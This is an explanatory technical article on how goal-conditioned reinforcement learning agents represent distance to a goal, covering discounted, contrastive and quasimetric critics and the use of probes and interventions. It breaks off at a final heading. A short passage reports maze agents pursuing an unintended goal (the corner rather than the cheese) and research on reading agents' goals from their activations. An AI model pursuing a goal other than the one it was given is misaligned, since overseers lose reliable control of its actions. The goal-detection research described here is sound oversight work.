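# How goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents represent the distance to their goal

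## What distance to a goal means for an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number as reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In the ordinary version, the reward defines a single task. A goal-conditioned agent also receives a goal as input and chooses its action based on both the current state and the goal. If the goal changes from the north door to the south door, the agent should walk the other way without retraining. The idea goes back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical modern set-up, in which every goal is a state to reach, the agent receives reward only on arrival, and one agent handles the whole family of tasks.

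A goal-conditioned agent may or may not represent internally how far it still has to go. Watching it walk to a door doesn't show whether it does, because many different internal procedures produce the same walk.

The agent relies mainly on two functions, both usually neural networks. The policy, or actor, takes the current state and the goal and returns an action. The value function, or critic, takes the same pair, sometimes with a candidate action, and estimates the return, which is the total reward still to come. The goal enters both networks as a vector, the goal representation, which might be the target's coordinates, an encoded image or a learned code. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* that every goal-representation method they know of joins this vector to the state and feeds the two together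 through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The numbers computed between input and output are called hidden activations, and nothing labels what they represent.

The critic is the obvious place to look for distance. A common reward scheme gives −1 for every step and 0 at the goal, so that, as Sakib and colleagues note, maximising return amounts to minimising steps. A good critic's output is then roughly a negative count of the steps left to the goal. When actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, there is no simple formula for the action the critic rates highest, so Chowdhury and colleagues train a separate actor to pick actions that score well. Once trained, the actor can run without the critic, so finding distance in the critic doesn't show whether the actor represents it too.

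### Several things to count

The simplest candidate is geometric distance, which uses only coordinates and so ignores obstacles. It can be the straight-line distance or the Manhattan distance (columns apart plus rows apart).

Temporal distance is the smallest number of actions that gets the agent from its state to the goal. It describes the best possible policy, which may not be the agent's own. In a world without chance, it is the length of the shortest path. Chance complicates this, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' example of a teleporter that sends the agent with equal odds to a place one step or ten steps from the goal. Counting the teleport itself, the trip takes either 2 or 11 steps, an average of 6.5. A method that learns from the luckiest recorded routes will estimate the distance as 2, and more data won't correct the error.

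The number of actions remaining under the agent's own policy can be much larger, or even infinite, since a bad policy may never reach the goal. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, avoid infinite distances by averaging only over runs that reached the goal. As they point out, the resulting distance ignores the risk of never getting there. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in two steps with some probability and otherwise ends in a trap, while a longer route always reaches the goal. The short route's distance is 2 however likely the trap is, so an agent that simply minimised this distance would always take the short route.

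The last candidate is the state-change count, the number of changes still needed in some chosen description of the state. Actions that leave the description unchanged, such as walking into a wall, do not add to the count. The count therefore depends on the description, and researchers who work with very similar grids choose different ones. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe the state by position only and let the agent step up, down, left or right. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) uses location and compass direction, so turning on the spot also changes the state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. Picking up a key then counts as a change, even if the agent had to walk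 away from the goal to get it. If the state includes a clock, every action changes the state, so the state-change count equals the action count.

An agent's distance to its goal also depends on two smaller choices. The first is what counts as reaching the goal. In a continuous space, an agent almost never reaches a point exactly. The usual solution, as Zhang and Stadie (2022) describe it in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, is to treat everything within a small radius as the goal. The radius is then part of the definition of distance. The second choice is whether to measure distance in steps or as a fraction of the run. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, labels each moment with the fraction of the run remaining, which is 1 at the start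 and near 0 at success. Runs of 50 and 500 steps start with the same label, so it measures progress through a run and gives little information about distance in steps.

### A wall in a 5×5 grid

A small example shows how much these quantities can differ. In a 5×5 grid, columns are numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and rows 1 to 5 from north to south. The agent (A) is at (1,3), facing east, and the goal (G) is at (5,3). Walls fill (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4).

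```
. . . . .
. . # . .
A . # . G
. . # . .
. . . . .
```

The Manhattan distance is 4, and so is the straight line. But the agent has to go round the wall through the top or bottom row, which takes two moves out, four across and two back: 8 changes of position. If it can step in any direction, the temporal distance is also 8. Many grid worlds do not allow that. In the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, an environment from the widely used MiniGrid collection, turning left, turning right and moving forward are separate actions. Any way round the wall then needs at least three turns, and the shortest trip takes 11 actions. One such trip goes like this:

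| Square and heading | Manhattan distance | Changes of position left | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3), east | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| (2,3), east | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| (2,3), north | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| (2,1), north | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (5,1), east | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (5,3), south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The turn at (2,3) takes an action but changes neither the position count nor the Manhattan distance. On the way up to (2,1), the Manhattan distance grows from 3 to 5 while the true remaining trip gets shorter. An agent that greedily reduced Manhattan distance would walk to (2,3) and stay there, blocked by the wall, so its own-policy distance is infinite. An agent that bumps into the wall once and then takes the best route needs 12 actions from the start, with the same 8 changes of position.

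Squares like (1,3) and (2,3) are detour states, which means that an obstacle makes their temporal distance to the goal larger than their geometric distance. They are useful because in an empty room, the temporal distance for an agent that moves in four directions is the same as the Manhattan distance, so no measurement there can show which of the two a network represents.

### Decodable, computed, used

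If someone says that the network of an agent in this grid "represents" distance to the goal, they could mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Distance is decodable if a probe, a small model trained on the activations, predicts it accurately for states and goals that were not in the probe's training data. The network probably computes distance if a simple readout gives the length of the detour around walls at some layer, the same kind of readout fails on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network, and researchers can trace how earlier layers combine position, goal and walls into that length. The policy uses distance if changing the distance information in the activations, and as little else as possible, changes the action to fit the new distance.

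Decodability is the easiest of these to establish. The raw map of the grid already determines the answer 8, so a probe powerful enough to do its own path-finding could get 8 from the input layer, before the agent's network has computed anything. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish between a property that is "computable from" the activations and one that is "encoded in" them. The same problem arises in neuroscience. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing before simple decoding works. They also give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze, whose brain may carry detailed, perfectly readable information about the texture of the walls that may not help the search.

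*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that what probes can decode and what a network uses can differ in both directions, in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of replacement flipped the answer, though probes there recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for language models. Deleting features that a probe relied on, but that the model's output was not sensitive to, flipped the model's answers substantially less often than deleting features that mattered to both.

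If intervening on part of an agent disrupts its policy, that is only weak evidence that the part represented distance to the goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (the part does a particular job). Its example is the zebra finch. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The effects differ because sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream.

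A more specific test starts from a hypothesis about how the agent uses distance. Suppose an agent that can move in four directions is at (2,3), compares the neighbouring squares' distances to the goal, and moves to the square with the smallest. The squares above and below are both 6 moves from the goal. Raising the stored distance for the upper square alone should reliably send the agent down, and raising all the neighbours' distances by the same amount should change nothing. An intervention that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce both results.

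Barez and colleagues warn that a network may still use a piece of information even if removing it from one place leaves behaviour unchanged, because the network may have a second copy elsewhere. This is a real possibility for maze agents in particular, because *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that the network it studied represents its goals in redundant, distributed ways.

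### What a readable distance could reveal

That maze network also shows why it is useful to read distance out of an agent, since it is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that misses its target is lost or is competently heading somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The later study found that the network headed for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. Strictly, this network is not a goal-conditioned agent, because it sees the cheese in its picture of the maze and has no separate goal input.

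Project Telos, a research project on detecting goals in AI systems, proposes using distance to distinguish an incompetent agent from one pursuing a different goal. The test is to move the goal and check whether the distance encoded in the agent's activations changes with it. If an agent that looks incompetent encodes a coherent distance to a different target, that would suggest it is pursuing that target.

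Separating the three claims matters because a network that encodes the agent's position and the walls also carries information about the distance to every square in the maze, including the corner and the cheese. A probe for "distance to the corner" could therefore succeed on an agent that isn't trying to reach the corner. Only evidence that the network computes the distance for one target in particular, or that the policy acts on that distance, points to a goal.

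The same reading might show whether an agent is getting closer to its goal by its own estimate. In one 9×9 grid, Project Telos found a policy that would move an agent back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever. If the network holds a single distance for each square, that distance cannot fall in both directions, so at least one of the two moves does not reduce it, and a reliable readout would show which.

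That last policy came from a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as does some of the other evidence on how agents represent distance. Arghal and colleagues give the model a grid written as text, tell it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and ask for one move at a time. The model counts as a goal-conditioned agent because its move depends on the current state and the goal in the prompt. But it did not learn these grids by reinforcement learning, so it has no critic for them and never received reward for reaching the goal. Any information it has about distance comes from its general training and the map in the prompt, so findings about it may not apply to a network that learned by reaching goals, or vice versa.

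## How a value function comes to contain distance

If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, and the rewards are summed without discounting, as in *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), then an accurate critic outputs exactly the negative of the temporal distance to the goal.

Most critics discount future reward instead. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration* (2018) gives a practical reason: discounting keeps values within fixed bounds, even for goals the agent can never reach. In a world without chance, the best discounted return is

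V(s,g) = −(1 + γ + γ^2 + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

where d is the temporal distance from state s to goal g. Rearranging gives γ^d = 1 + (1 − γ)V, and taking logarithms gives the distance:

d = ln(1 + (1 − γ)V) / ln γ

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion to get step counts from trained critics. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, an agent that moves in four directions starts 8 steps from the goal. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start is −7.73, which the formula converts back to 8. The Manhattan distance of 4 would correspond to a value of −3.94, so an accurate critic's output includes the detour around the wall.

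Some methods give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 before then. The value is then γ^d, which is the same curve shifted and rescaled.

### Why far distances blur

One extra step lowers the value by γ^d, so each step lowers it by less than the one before. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the distances the formula would return if the critic's output were wrong by 0.5 in either direction.

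| True distance | Value | Change from one more step | Distance read with an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −7.73 | 0.92 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| 100 | −63.40 | 0.37 | 99 to 101 |
| 500 | −99.34 | 0.007 | 444 to 642 |

An unreachable goal has a value of −100, only 0.66 below the value of a goal 500 steps away. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) derives the same shrinking factor for the gap in value between behaviour that eventually reaches the goal and behaviour that fails.

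With a larger discount factor γ, the value changes more with each step when the goal is far away. At a distance of 500, one step changes the value by 0.08 if γ = 0.995, about twelve times as much as if γ = 0.99. But errors in learned values also tend to grow as the goal gets further away. For this reason, *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a critic whose noise is proportional to distance, even though it uses no discounting.

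Another remedy is to treat k steps as a single step, so that the value depends on d/k instead of the distance d. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) show that this widens the differences in value between states far from the goal but narrows them between states close to it. With γ = 0.99, the values of states 500 and 475 steps from the goal differ by 0.19 if k is 1 and by 1.89 if k is 5. For states 30 and 5 steps away, the same change in k reduces the difference from 21.1 to 4.9. The k that best separates neighboring states at distance d is roughly −d ln γ, or about d/100 here, so no single k suits every distance. They therefore make k an input to the critic and train one network on many values of it.

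### How training fills in the distances

The critic learns distances through the one-step Bellman update, without being given any. The update sets a state's value to −1 plus γ times the value of the best neighbouring state, and keeps the goal's value at 0.

Suppose every square in the 5×5 grid starts with a value of 0, and the update applies to all squares at once. After one round, every square except the goal has the value −1, which converts to a distance of 1. This is right for the squares next to the goal and too low for the others. After two rounds, every square two or more moves from the goal has a distance of 2. After n rounds, each square's distance is n or its true distance, whichever is smaller. Correct distances spread outward from the goal by one move per round, going around the wall. The distance for the agent's starting square reaches 4, its Manhattan distance, after four rounds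 and 8 after eight.

A neural network fits its values to targets that are themselves estimates. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that each update therefore inherits the error of the one before, and that a goal T steps away needs on the order of T updates. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, add that standard training picks examples in no particular order. The network may therefore learn a long distance from estimates of shorter ones that are still wrong.

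Their alternative uses the fact that distances along a route add up, so values of the form γ^d multiply. The method repeatedly cuts a recorded route in half until it reaches single steps, whose value is known to be γ. It then trains on the short pieces before the longer ones. A route of 512 steps needs 9 levels of combination instead of up to 512 successive updates. This procedure estimates the length of the recorded route, which may be longer than necessary, so the researchers added a training objective to find shortcuts by joining pieces of different routes. Performance fell when they removed either part.

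#### Goals chosen in hindsight

The Bellman update needs examples in which the agent reaches the goal. An untrained agent rarely does, so almost every reward it receives is −1.

Two earlier developments led to the usual solution. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, single networks that take a state and a goal and estimate values even for goals they have not been trained on. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which relabels a run that missed its goal as if a state the agent did reach had been the goal. A run of 50 steps contains 1,275 pairs of an earlier and a later state, each an example of getting from one state to another.

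*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) uses a common recipe in which the critic trains on a mixture of goals. Half are later states from the same run, 20% are the current state and 30% are random states from anywhere in the data. The current-state goals teach the critic that the distance is zero when the agent is already at its goal. The random goals let it learn distances between states that no single run connected.

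Opryshko and colleagues emphasise that this training never measures distance in space. The reward is 0 only if the relabelled goal is the agent's current state, which the program checks by comparing where the two states occur in the recording. The critic's distances therefore come from counting steps, though coordinates can still influence them through the network's input.

The data also affect which distance the critic learns. A critic that fits the average outcome learns how long the recorded behaviour took on average. Many methods that learn from fixed data instead penalise underestimates of value more than overestimates, which moves the estimate towards the best recorded behaviour. If the difference in penalty is moderate, the learned distance lies between the average and shortest recorded trip lengths.

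A critic doesn't learn reliable values for states missing from its training data. *Adjust Planning Strategies to Accommodate Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes this problem in states very close to the goal. Training episodes ended as soon as the agent came within a set radius of the goal, so no examples started inside that radius, and the values there were unreliable.

### Where value and expected time disagree

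When chance affects the length of a trip, a discounted value no longer corresponds to the expected number of steps. Suppose route A always takes 10 steps, while route B takes 1 step with probability 0.9 and 100 steps with probability 0.1. Let T be the number of steps taken, and let the discount factor γ be 0.99.

| | Expected steps | Expected γ^T | Value at −1 per step | Distance from the formula |
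|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0.904 | −9.56 | 10 |
| Route B | 10.9 | 0.928 | −7.24 | 7.5 |

Route B takes longer on average, but a perfectly accurate critic assigns it a higher value. Each extra step lowers the value by less than the one before, so a rare delay of 100 steps lowers it less than in proportion to the delay's length. The formula can therefore never return more than the expected number of steps, and it returns less whenever the length is uncertain. With γ = 0.999, route A has the higher value instead, at 0.9900 compared with 0.9896 for route B.

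Discounted values also reflect the risk of never reaching the goal. Chowdhury and colleagues note that γ^T can be read as the probability of reaching the goal before the run ends, if each step has a 1 − γ chance of ending it. With γ = 0.99, a two-step route that ends in a trap half the time has a value of 0.49, about the same as a 71-step route that always reaches the goal. Converting the critic's output into steps would therefore give 71, although every successful trip takes two.

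Hindsight relabelling also introduces a bias. Suppose an action leads to either of two places by chance. A goal taken from later in the run is always one the agent reached from the place where it happened to land, so the critic overestimates the action's value for reaching that goal. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by weighting each goal by how reachable it was from the actual landing place, relative to the average over all the places where the agent could have landed.

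### Critics that count steps directly

A critic can also predict the number of steps directly. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) takes two states from the same run and trains a network to predict how many steps separated them. To make the problem easier, it divides the possible distances into bins and trains the network to predict the bin.

Zhang and Stadie define a step count that also works in continuous spaces. They weight each number of further steps by the discounted likelihood of being at the goal after that many steps, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The critic's value is minus the weighted average number of steps.

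This estimate is recursive, much like the Bellman update. It is 0 if the next state is the goal, and otherwise −1 plus the estimate from the next state. The recursion weights these two cases by how likely the agent is to reach the goal immediately rather than later.

Despite its name, this step count does not equal expected time either. If the agent passes through the goal only once, the definition gives about 4.9 steps for route B, counting the first action, and 10 for route A. The discount again gives the long delay less weight. Because the weights always add up to 1, the count also leaves out trips that never arrive, like Hartikainen and colleagues' distance.

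Zhang and Stadie use their definition to explain why a reward of −1 before the goal and 0 at it often works better than 0 before and 1 at it. If the agent keeps collecting the 1 for as long as it stays at the goal, the two sets of values differ only by a constant, 1/(1 − γ). In their simulated robot-arm tasks, though, the −1 and 0 version was crucial to success, and they attribute the other version's unstable learning to the large constant. On five tasks with a limited set of actions, the −1 and 0 version was clearly better only on a lunar-landing task. On the other four, the two versions' success rates were within about three percentage points of each other.

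Goal-Conditioned Distance Learning, which Vélez García and colleagues introduced as a diagnostic tool, does not use discounting. Its critic outputs a number between −1 and 0, and multiplying it by minus the maximum number of steps allowed gives the distance in steps. If the limit is 1,000 steps, each additional step from the goal lowers the output by 0.001, at any distance. As a share of its full range, the output of a discounted critic with γ = 0.99 changes about nine times as much per step at distance 8, but only about a fifteenth as much at distance 500.

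Evenly spaced estimates may still not give a useful distance. Vélez García and colleagues tracked the critic's estimate of the distance to the goal while a robot arm successfully moved a cube to its target. When the goal was a full state of 28 numbers, including the arm's joint angles and velocities, the estimate stayed near its maximum even as the cube arrived, and the arm had not matched all the numbers. When the goal specified only the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached. Agents trained on full-state goals still succeeded at this task 65% of the time, so an agent can often reach its target even if its critic measures progress poorly.

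### How accurate learned critics are

The most direct test compares a critic's distances with true shortest paths. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) did this in a grid of four rooms joined by narrow openings, and found that a critic trained with hindsight relabelling underestimated the distance to faraway goals. The researchers suspected that the cause was the Bellman update, which uses the value of the best-looking neighbour. When the neighbours' values are noisy, the highest is often an overestimate, and overestimating the value means underestimating the distance. *Adjust Planning Strategies to Accommodate Reinforcement Learning Agents* also found that values were accurate only in a small area around the agent, and that the critic's estimates placed some distant pairs of states close together.

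Other studies check whether the critic puts states in the right order. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, found that in robot-arm tasks, learned values rose consistently along the best routes to the goal. Dutenhefner and colleagues found a much weaker signal in a large maze. They took pairs of states 25 steps apart on recorded routes and compared the difference in value with the progress made along the shortest path. For an ordinary critic, the rank correlation between the two fell to about 0 at a distance of 0.4 on their scale, which means that its values no longer indicated which moves bring the agent closer. A critic that treated 8 steps as one still had a correlation of about 0.5 at twice that distance.

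Opryshko and colleagues tested whether learned distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that going from a to c should never take longer than going from a to b and then from b to c. They checked a million triples of states in each of two giant mazes, using critics from two common methods, HIQL and GCIQL. Among triples whose distances were all short, 8 to 13% broke the rule, by an average of 1.2 to 3.1 steps. Among triples from anywhere in the maze, at most 6% broke it, but by an average of 575 to 588 steps. One would expect errors that large if small errors in value become huge errors in steps at long range. Quasimetric critics, whose structure enforces the rule, had almost no violations.

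Consistency is not accuracy, however. Straight-line distance obeys the rule perfectly and ignores every wall.

The same researchers then used the short distances to plan. Their program linked 4,000 recorded states into a graph, with distances from the critic and heavy penalties for long hops, and gave the agent a series of nearby subgoals. With HIQL, success in a giant maze rose from 0 to 81% for a simulated ball, from 1 to 79% for a four-legged robot and from 4 to 78% for a humanoid. But when straight-line distances replaced the critic's, success was still 83%, 60% and 73%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on anything the critic learned about walls. Their map of one critic's distances to a single goal is better evidence that a critic learns about walls, because it shows walls as barriers and corridors as easy routes.

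## Critics that store distance between two embeddings

Most of the critics described so far take in the state and the goal together and estimate distance in a single output unit. Another family of critics encodes the two inputs separately. A state encoder network turns the state (often with a candidate action) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a goal encoder network does the same for the goal. A short formula then combines the two embeddings into a value or a distance, such as their inner product (multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results) or the distance between them.

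These critics represent distance in the relation between the state embedding and the goal embedding. No single unit in either encoder can represent it, because the state encoder never receives the goal and the goal encoder never receives the state. A goal therefore has the same embedding wherever the agent is, as Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAGR*.

A linear probe can't recover the distance even when it is given both embeddings, because it can only add a number that depends on the state to a number that depends on the goal. For two neighbouring squares, x and y, the distances from x to x and from y to y are both 0, while those from x to y and from y to x are both 1. Any sum of a state part and a goal part gives the first two distances the same total as the last two, but the true totals are 0 and 2. A probe for these critics has to compare the embeddings, for example by multiplying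 them, as the critic's own formula does.

### Contrastive critics

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train the two encoders on a classification task: does this state come later in the same run, or is it from somewhere else? One training step of their method, contrastive RL, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of state-action pairs from recorded runs.
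2. For each pair, draw a number of steps k, with probability proportional to γ^k, and take the state k steps later in the same run as the goal.
3. Embed all the pairs and all the goals, and compute the inner product of every pair with every goal.
4. Adjust both encoders to raise the inner products of the true matches and lower the others.

The step uses no reward and no Bellman update, so estimates don't inherit errors from earlier estimates.

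The inner product, f, acts as the log-odds that a goal belongs with a state-action pair. Matching goals occur with probability p(g|s,a), the discounted probability of finding the agent at g after it takes action a in state s. Mismatched goals occur with probability p(g), the overall share of g among the sampled goals. If matches and mismatches count equally in training, the best possible critic is

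f*(s,a,g) = ln [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g|s,a) is a value function for a reward equal to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal.

Now suppose there is no chance involved, and the agent reaches the goal after exactly d steps and stays there. Then

p(g|s,a) = (1 − γ)(γ^d + γ^(d+1) + …) = γ^d

f*(s,a,g) = d ln γ − ln p(g)

The score falls linearly with distance. With γ = 0.99, each extra step lowers it by about 0.01, whether the goal is 8 steps away or 500, whereas the ordinary discounted value flattens out at long range. Long distances are still hard to learn because only about 0.7% of the goals sampled in training lie 500 or more steps ahead.

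The second term, −ln p(g), is an offset that depends on how common the goal is in the data. Suppose one goal makes up 10% of the sampled goals and another makes up 1%. The common goal has a score of 2.29 from one step away, while the rare goal has a score of 2.60 from 200 steps away. Anyone who read the scores as closeness would wrongly conclude that the rare goal is closer. The offset doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, because the goal is then fixed and every candidate action has the same offset.

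The critic also measures distance under the recorded behaviour, pooled over runs that may have had different goals. If the recorded agent wandered, d is the length of the route it took, which may be much longer than the shortest path.

A single action may also reveal little about where a run is heading, especially in noisy data. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, gave the critic three consecutive actions instead of one and trained the actor to output three at a time. Average success rose by 32% on robot-arm tasks with recorded data and by 93% on simulated locomotion and navigation tasks where the agent collected its own data. They attribute part of the gain to better embeddings, since a sequence of actions carries more information about the goal.

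### Removing the goal's offset

To compare distances to different goals, one needs to get rid of the offset. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, do so by subtracting the score for the current state from the score the goal has with itself:

d_SD(s,g) = f*(g,g) − f*(s,g) = ln [ p(g|g) / p(g|s) ]

Both scores contain −ln p(g), so it cancels. They call the result the successor distance. (They also define a version that includes the action.)

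Splitting each trip at the moment of arrival shows how the successor distance relates to step counts. Let H be the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. After that, its future is the same as if it had started at the goal, so p(g|s) equals p(g|g) times the average of γ^H. The successor distance is therefore −ln of the average of γ^H. If the trip always takes d steps, this distance is d × (−ln γ), and dividing it by −ln γ gives d. The result holds even if the agent leaves the goal after reaching it.

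When chance affects the trip, the successor distance has the same bias as a discounted value, and it again gives 7.5 steps for route B from earlier.

The distance defined by Myers and colleagues obeys the triangle inequality even in a stochastic environment. If the agent plans to reach the goal through a waypoint, the average of γ^H for that plan is the product of the averages for its two legs. The best plan overall has an average at least as high. Taking −ln turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, so the distance from s to g is at most the distance from s to the waypoint plus the distance from the waypoint to g. Their proof covers environments with a finite or countable set of states, and the distance can be infinite if the agent cannot reach the goal.

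There are two ways to train the distance. In the one-step method, the critic is c(g) − d(s,a,g). The network that computes d always obeys the triangle inequality, and c is a learned function of the goal alone that absorbs the offset and is discarded after training. The two-step method first trains an ordinary contrastive critic, then fits a second network to the difference between the critic's scores.

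In a small navigation task, the recorded runs were one-way trips along four kinds of route, and many goals required joining pieces of different routes. The agent reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. On the two datasets of a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, the one-step method succeeded 68% and 75% of the time, compared with 49% and 54% for contrastive RL. All the networks in this comparison were small. Since both methods learn from the same kind of contrastive task, much of the improvement probably comes from enforcing the triangle inequality.

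### Distances that depend on direction

Imagine a ledge. The agent can drop from the top to the bottom in 1 step, but walking back up takes 9.

A symmetric embedding uses one encoder for both states and goals and takes the straight-line distance between the two outputs as the distance to the goal. Researchers also call this a Hilbert embedding, after Hilbert space, which generalises ordinary space to any number of dimensions. However many dimensions the embedding has, the straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a trip that is longer one way than the other. If the true distances are 1 and 9, for example, an embedding that stores 5 is wrong by 4 in each direction.

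A symmetric distance between embeddings, such as Euclidean distance, can fail to match the number of steps between states even when every trip is equally long in both directions. In a 2×2 block of open squares, an agent that moves in four directions needs 1 step to reach a neighbouring square and 2 steps to reach the diagonally opposite one. If Euclidean distance matched these counts, two opposite squares would be embedded 2 apart, and each of the other two squares would be 1 from both. Only the midpoint is 1 from both, so the other two squares would have the same embedding and be 0 apart instead of 2.

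A quasimetric is a distance that need not be the same in both directions. It is never negative, the distance from any state to itself is 0, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that when each step before the goal carries a penalty, the lowest possible total penalty is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the lowest total penalty in some environment. The total penalty under a suboptimal policy may violate the triangle inequality.

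Some networks guarantee these properties through the formula that turns the two embeddings into a distance. A simple version subtracts the goal's embedding from the state's and takes the largest entry of the difference, or 0 if every entry is negative. Suppose the top of the ledge has the embedding (1, 0) and the bottom has (0, 9). From top to bottom, the differences are 1 and −9, so the distance is 1. From bottom to top, they are −1 and 9, so the distance is 9.

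#### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, Quasimetric RL, trains such a network to maximize the average distance between randomly chosen states and goals, while keeping the distance across any recorded step no greater than the cost of that step.

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which stop moving when the shortest chain is taut. In the 5×5 grid with the wall, each move costs 1, so the triangle inequality keeps the distance between two squares from exceeding the length of any route between them. The shortest route from the agent to the goal has 8 moves, so training increases the distance until it reaches 8. If the network can represent every quasimetric and the data cover every step, the best solution is exactly the temporal distance.

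This argument assumes that the environment is deterministic. In the earlier teleporter example, the constraint applies to the lucky jump as it does to any other recorded step, so the distance can be at most 2.

Wang and colleagues compared learned distances with true ones in MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's position and velocity into a 160×160 grid, computed the true distances and trained on data from random driving. Gravity makes the distances strongly asymmetric. The table shows the scores of agents trained for many goals, scaled so that a planner that knows the true dynamics scores 100.

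| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| Same objective, symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Q-learning (Bellman updates) | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |

Only Quasimetric RL recovered the structure of the true distances. The contrastive critic's map mostly looked like the distances for a random driver, as expected from a method that measures recorded behaviour. The contrastive critic's score on the nine goals also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33.

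However, the scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of the distances, because an agent that picks the best of a few actions only needs the distances in the right order. Q-learning with a quasimetric performed as well as Quasimetric RL, although its map missed finer details. The agent with the symmetric distance still reached the top of the hill, even though that distance can't be right in both directions.

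The guarantee also doesn't ensure good results on harder tasks. Korniak and colleagues reproduce published results from OGBench, a standard benchmark for goal-conditioned agents that learn from recorded data. On robot-arm tasks, Quasimetric RL averaged a 1% success rate at moving cubes and 0% at button puzzles. GCIQL, a more conventional critic, averaged 28% and 37%.

#### Adding chance back in

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Temporal Metric Distillation, which combines the contrastive and quasimetric approaches. The method starts from a contrastive task, which measures distance under the recorded behaviour, and adds two constraints that move this distance towards its value under the best behaviour.

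The first constraint treats each state-action pair as a separate point and sets the distance from a state to any of its state-action pairs to 0, since choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, the state is then no further from the goal than the pair containing its best action, even if the agent in the recorded data rarely took that action.

The second constraint makes distances consistent across one step by averaging over where the action might lead:

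e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ × average of e^(−d(s′,g))

where s′ is the next state. For the teleporter with γ = 0.99, this gives 6.4 steps, close to the true average of 6.5. Myers and colleagues prove that applying the constraints repeatedly leads to the best possible successor distance, provided that the data cover all states and actions.

The results support the claim about chance, with some exceptions. In a maze with teleporters, where a simulated four-legged robot learned from exploratory data, the method succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 20% for contrastive RL and 2% for Quasimetric RL. In a teleporter maze with a simulated ball, it succeeded 29% of the time and the other two 4% and 9%, but GCIVL, a conventional critic without quasimetric structure, reached 44%. In giant mazes with a humanoid, it was the best of seven methods but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

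### Describing a goal by its distances

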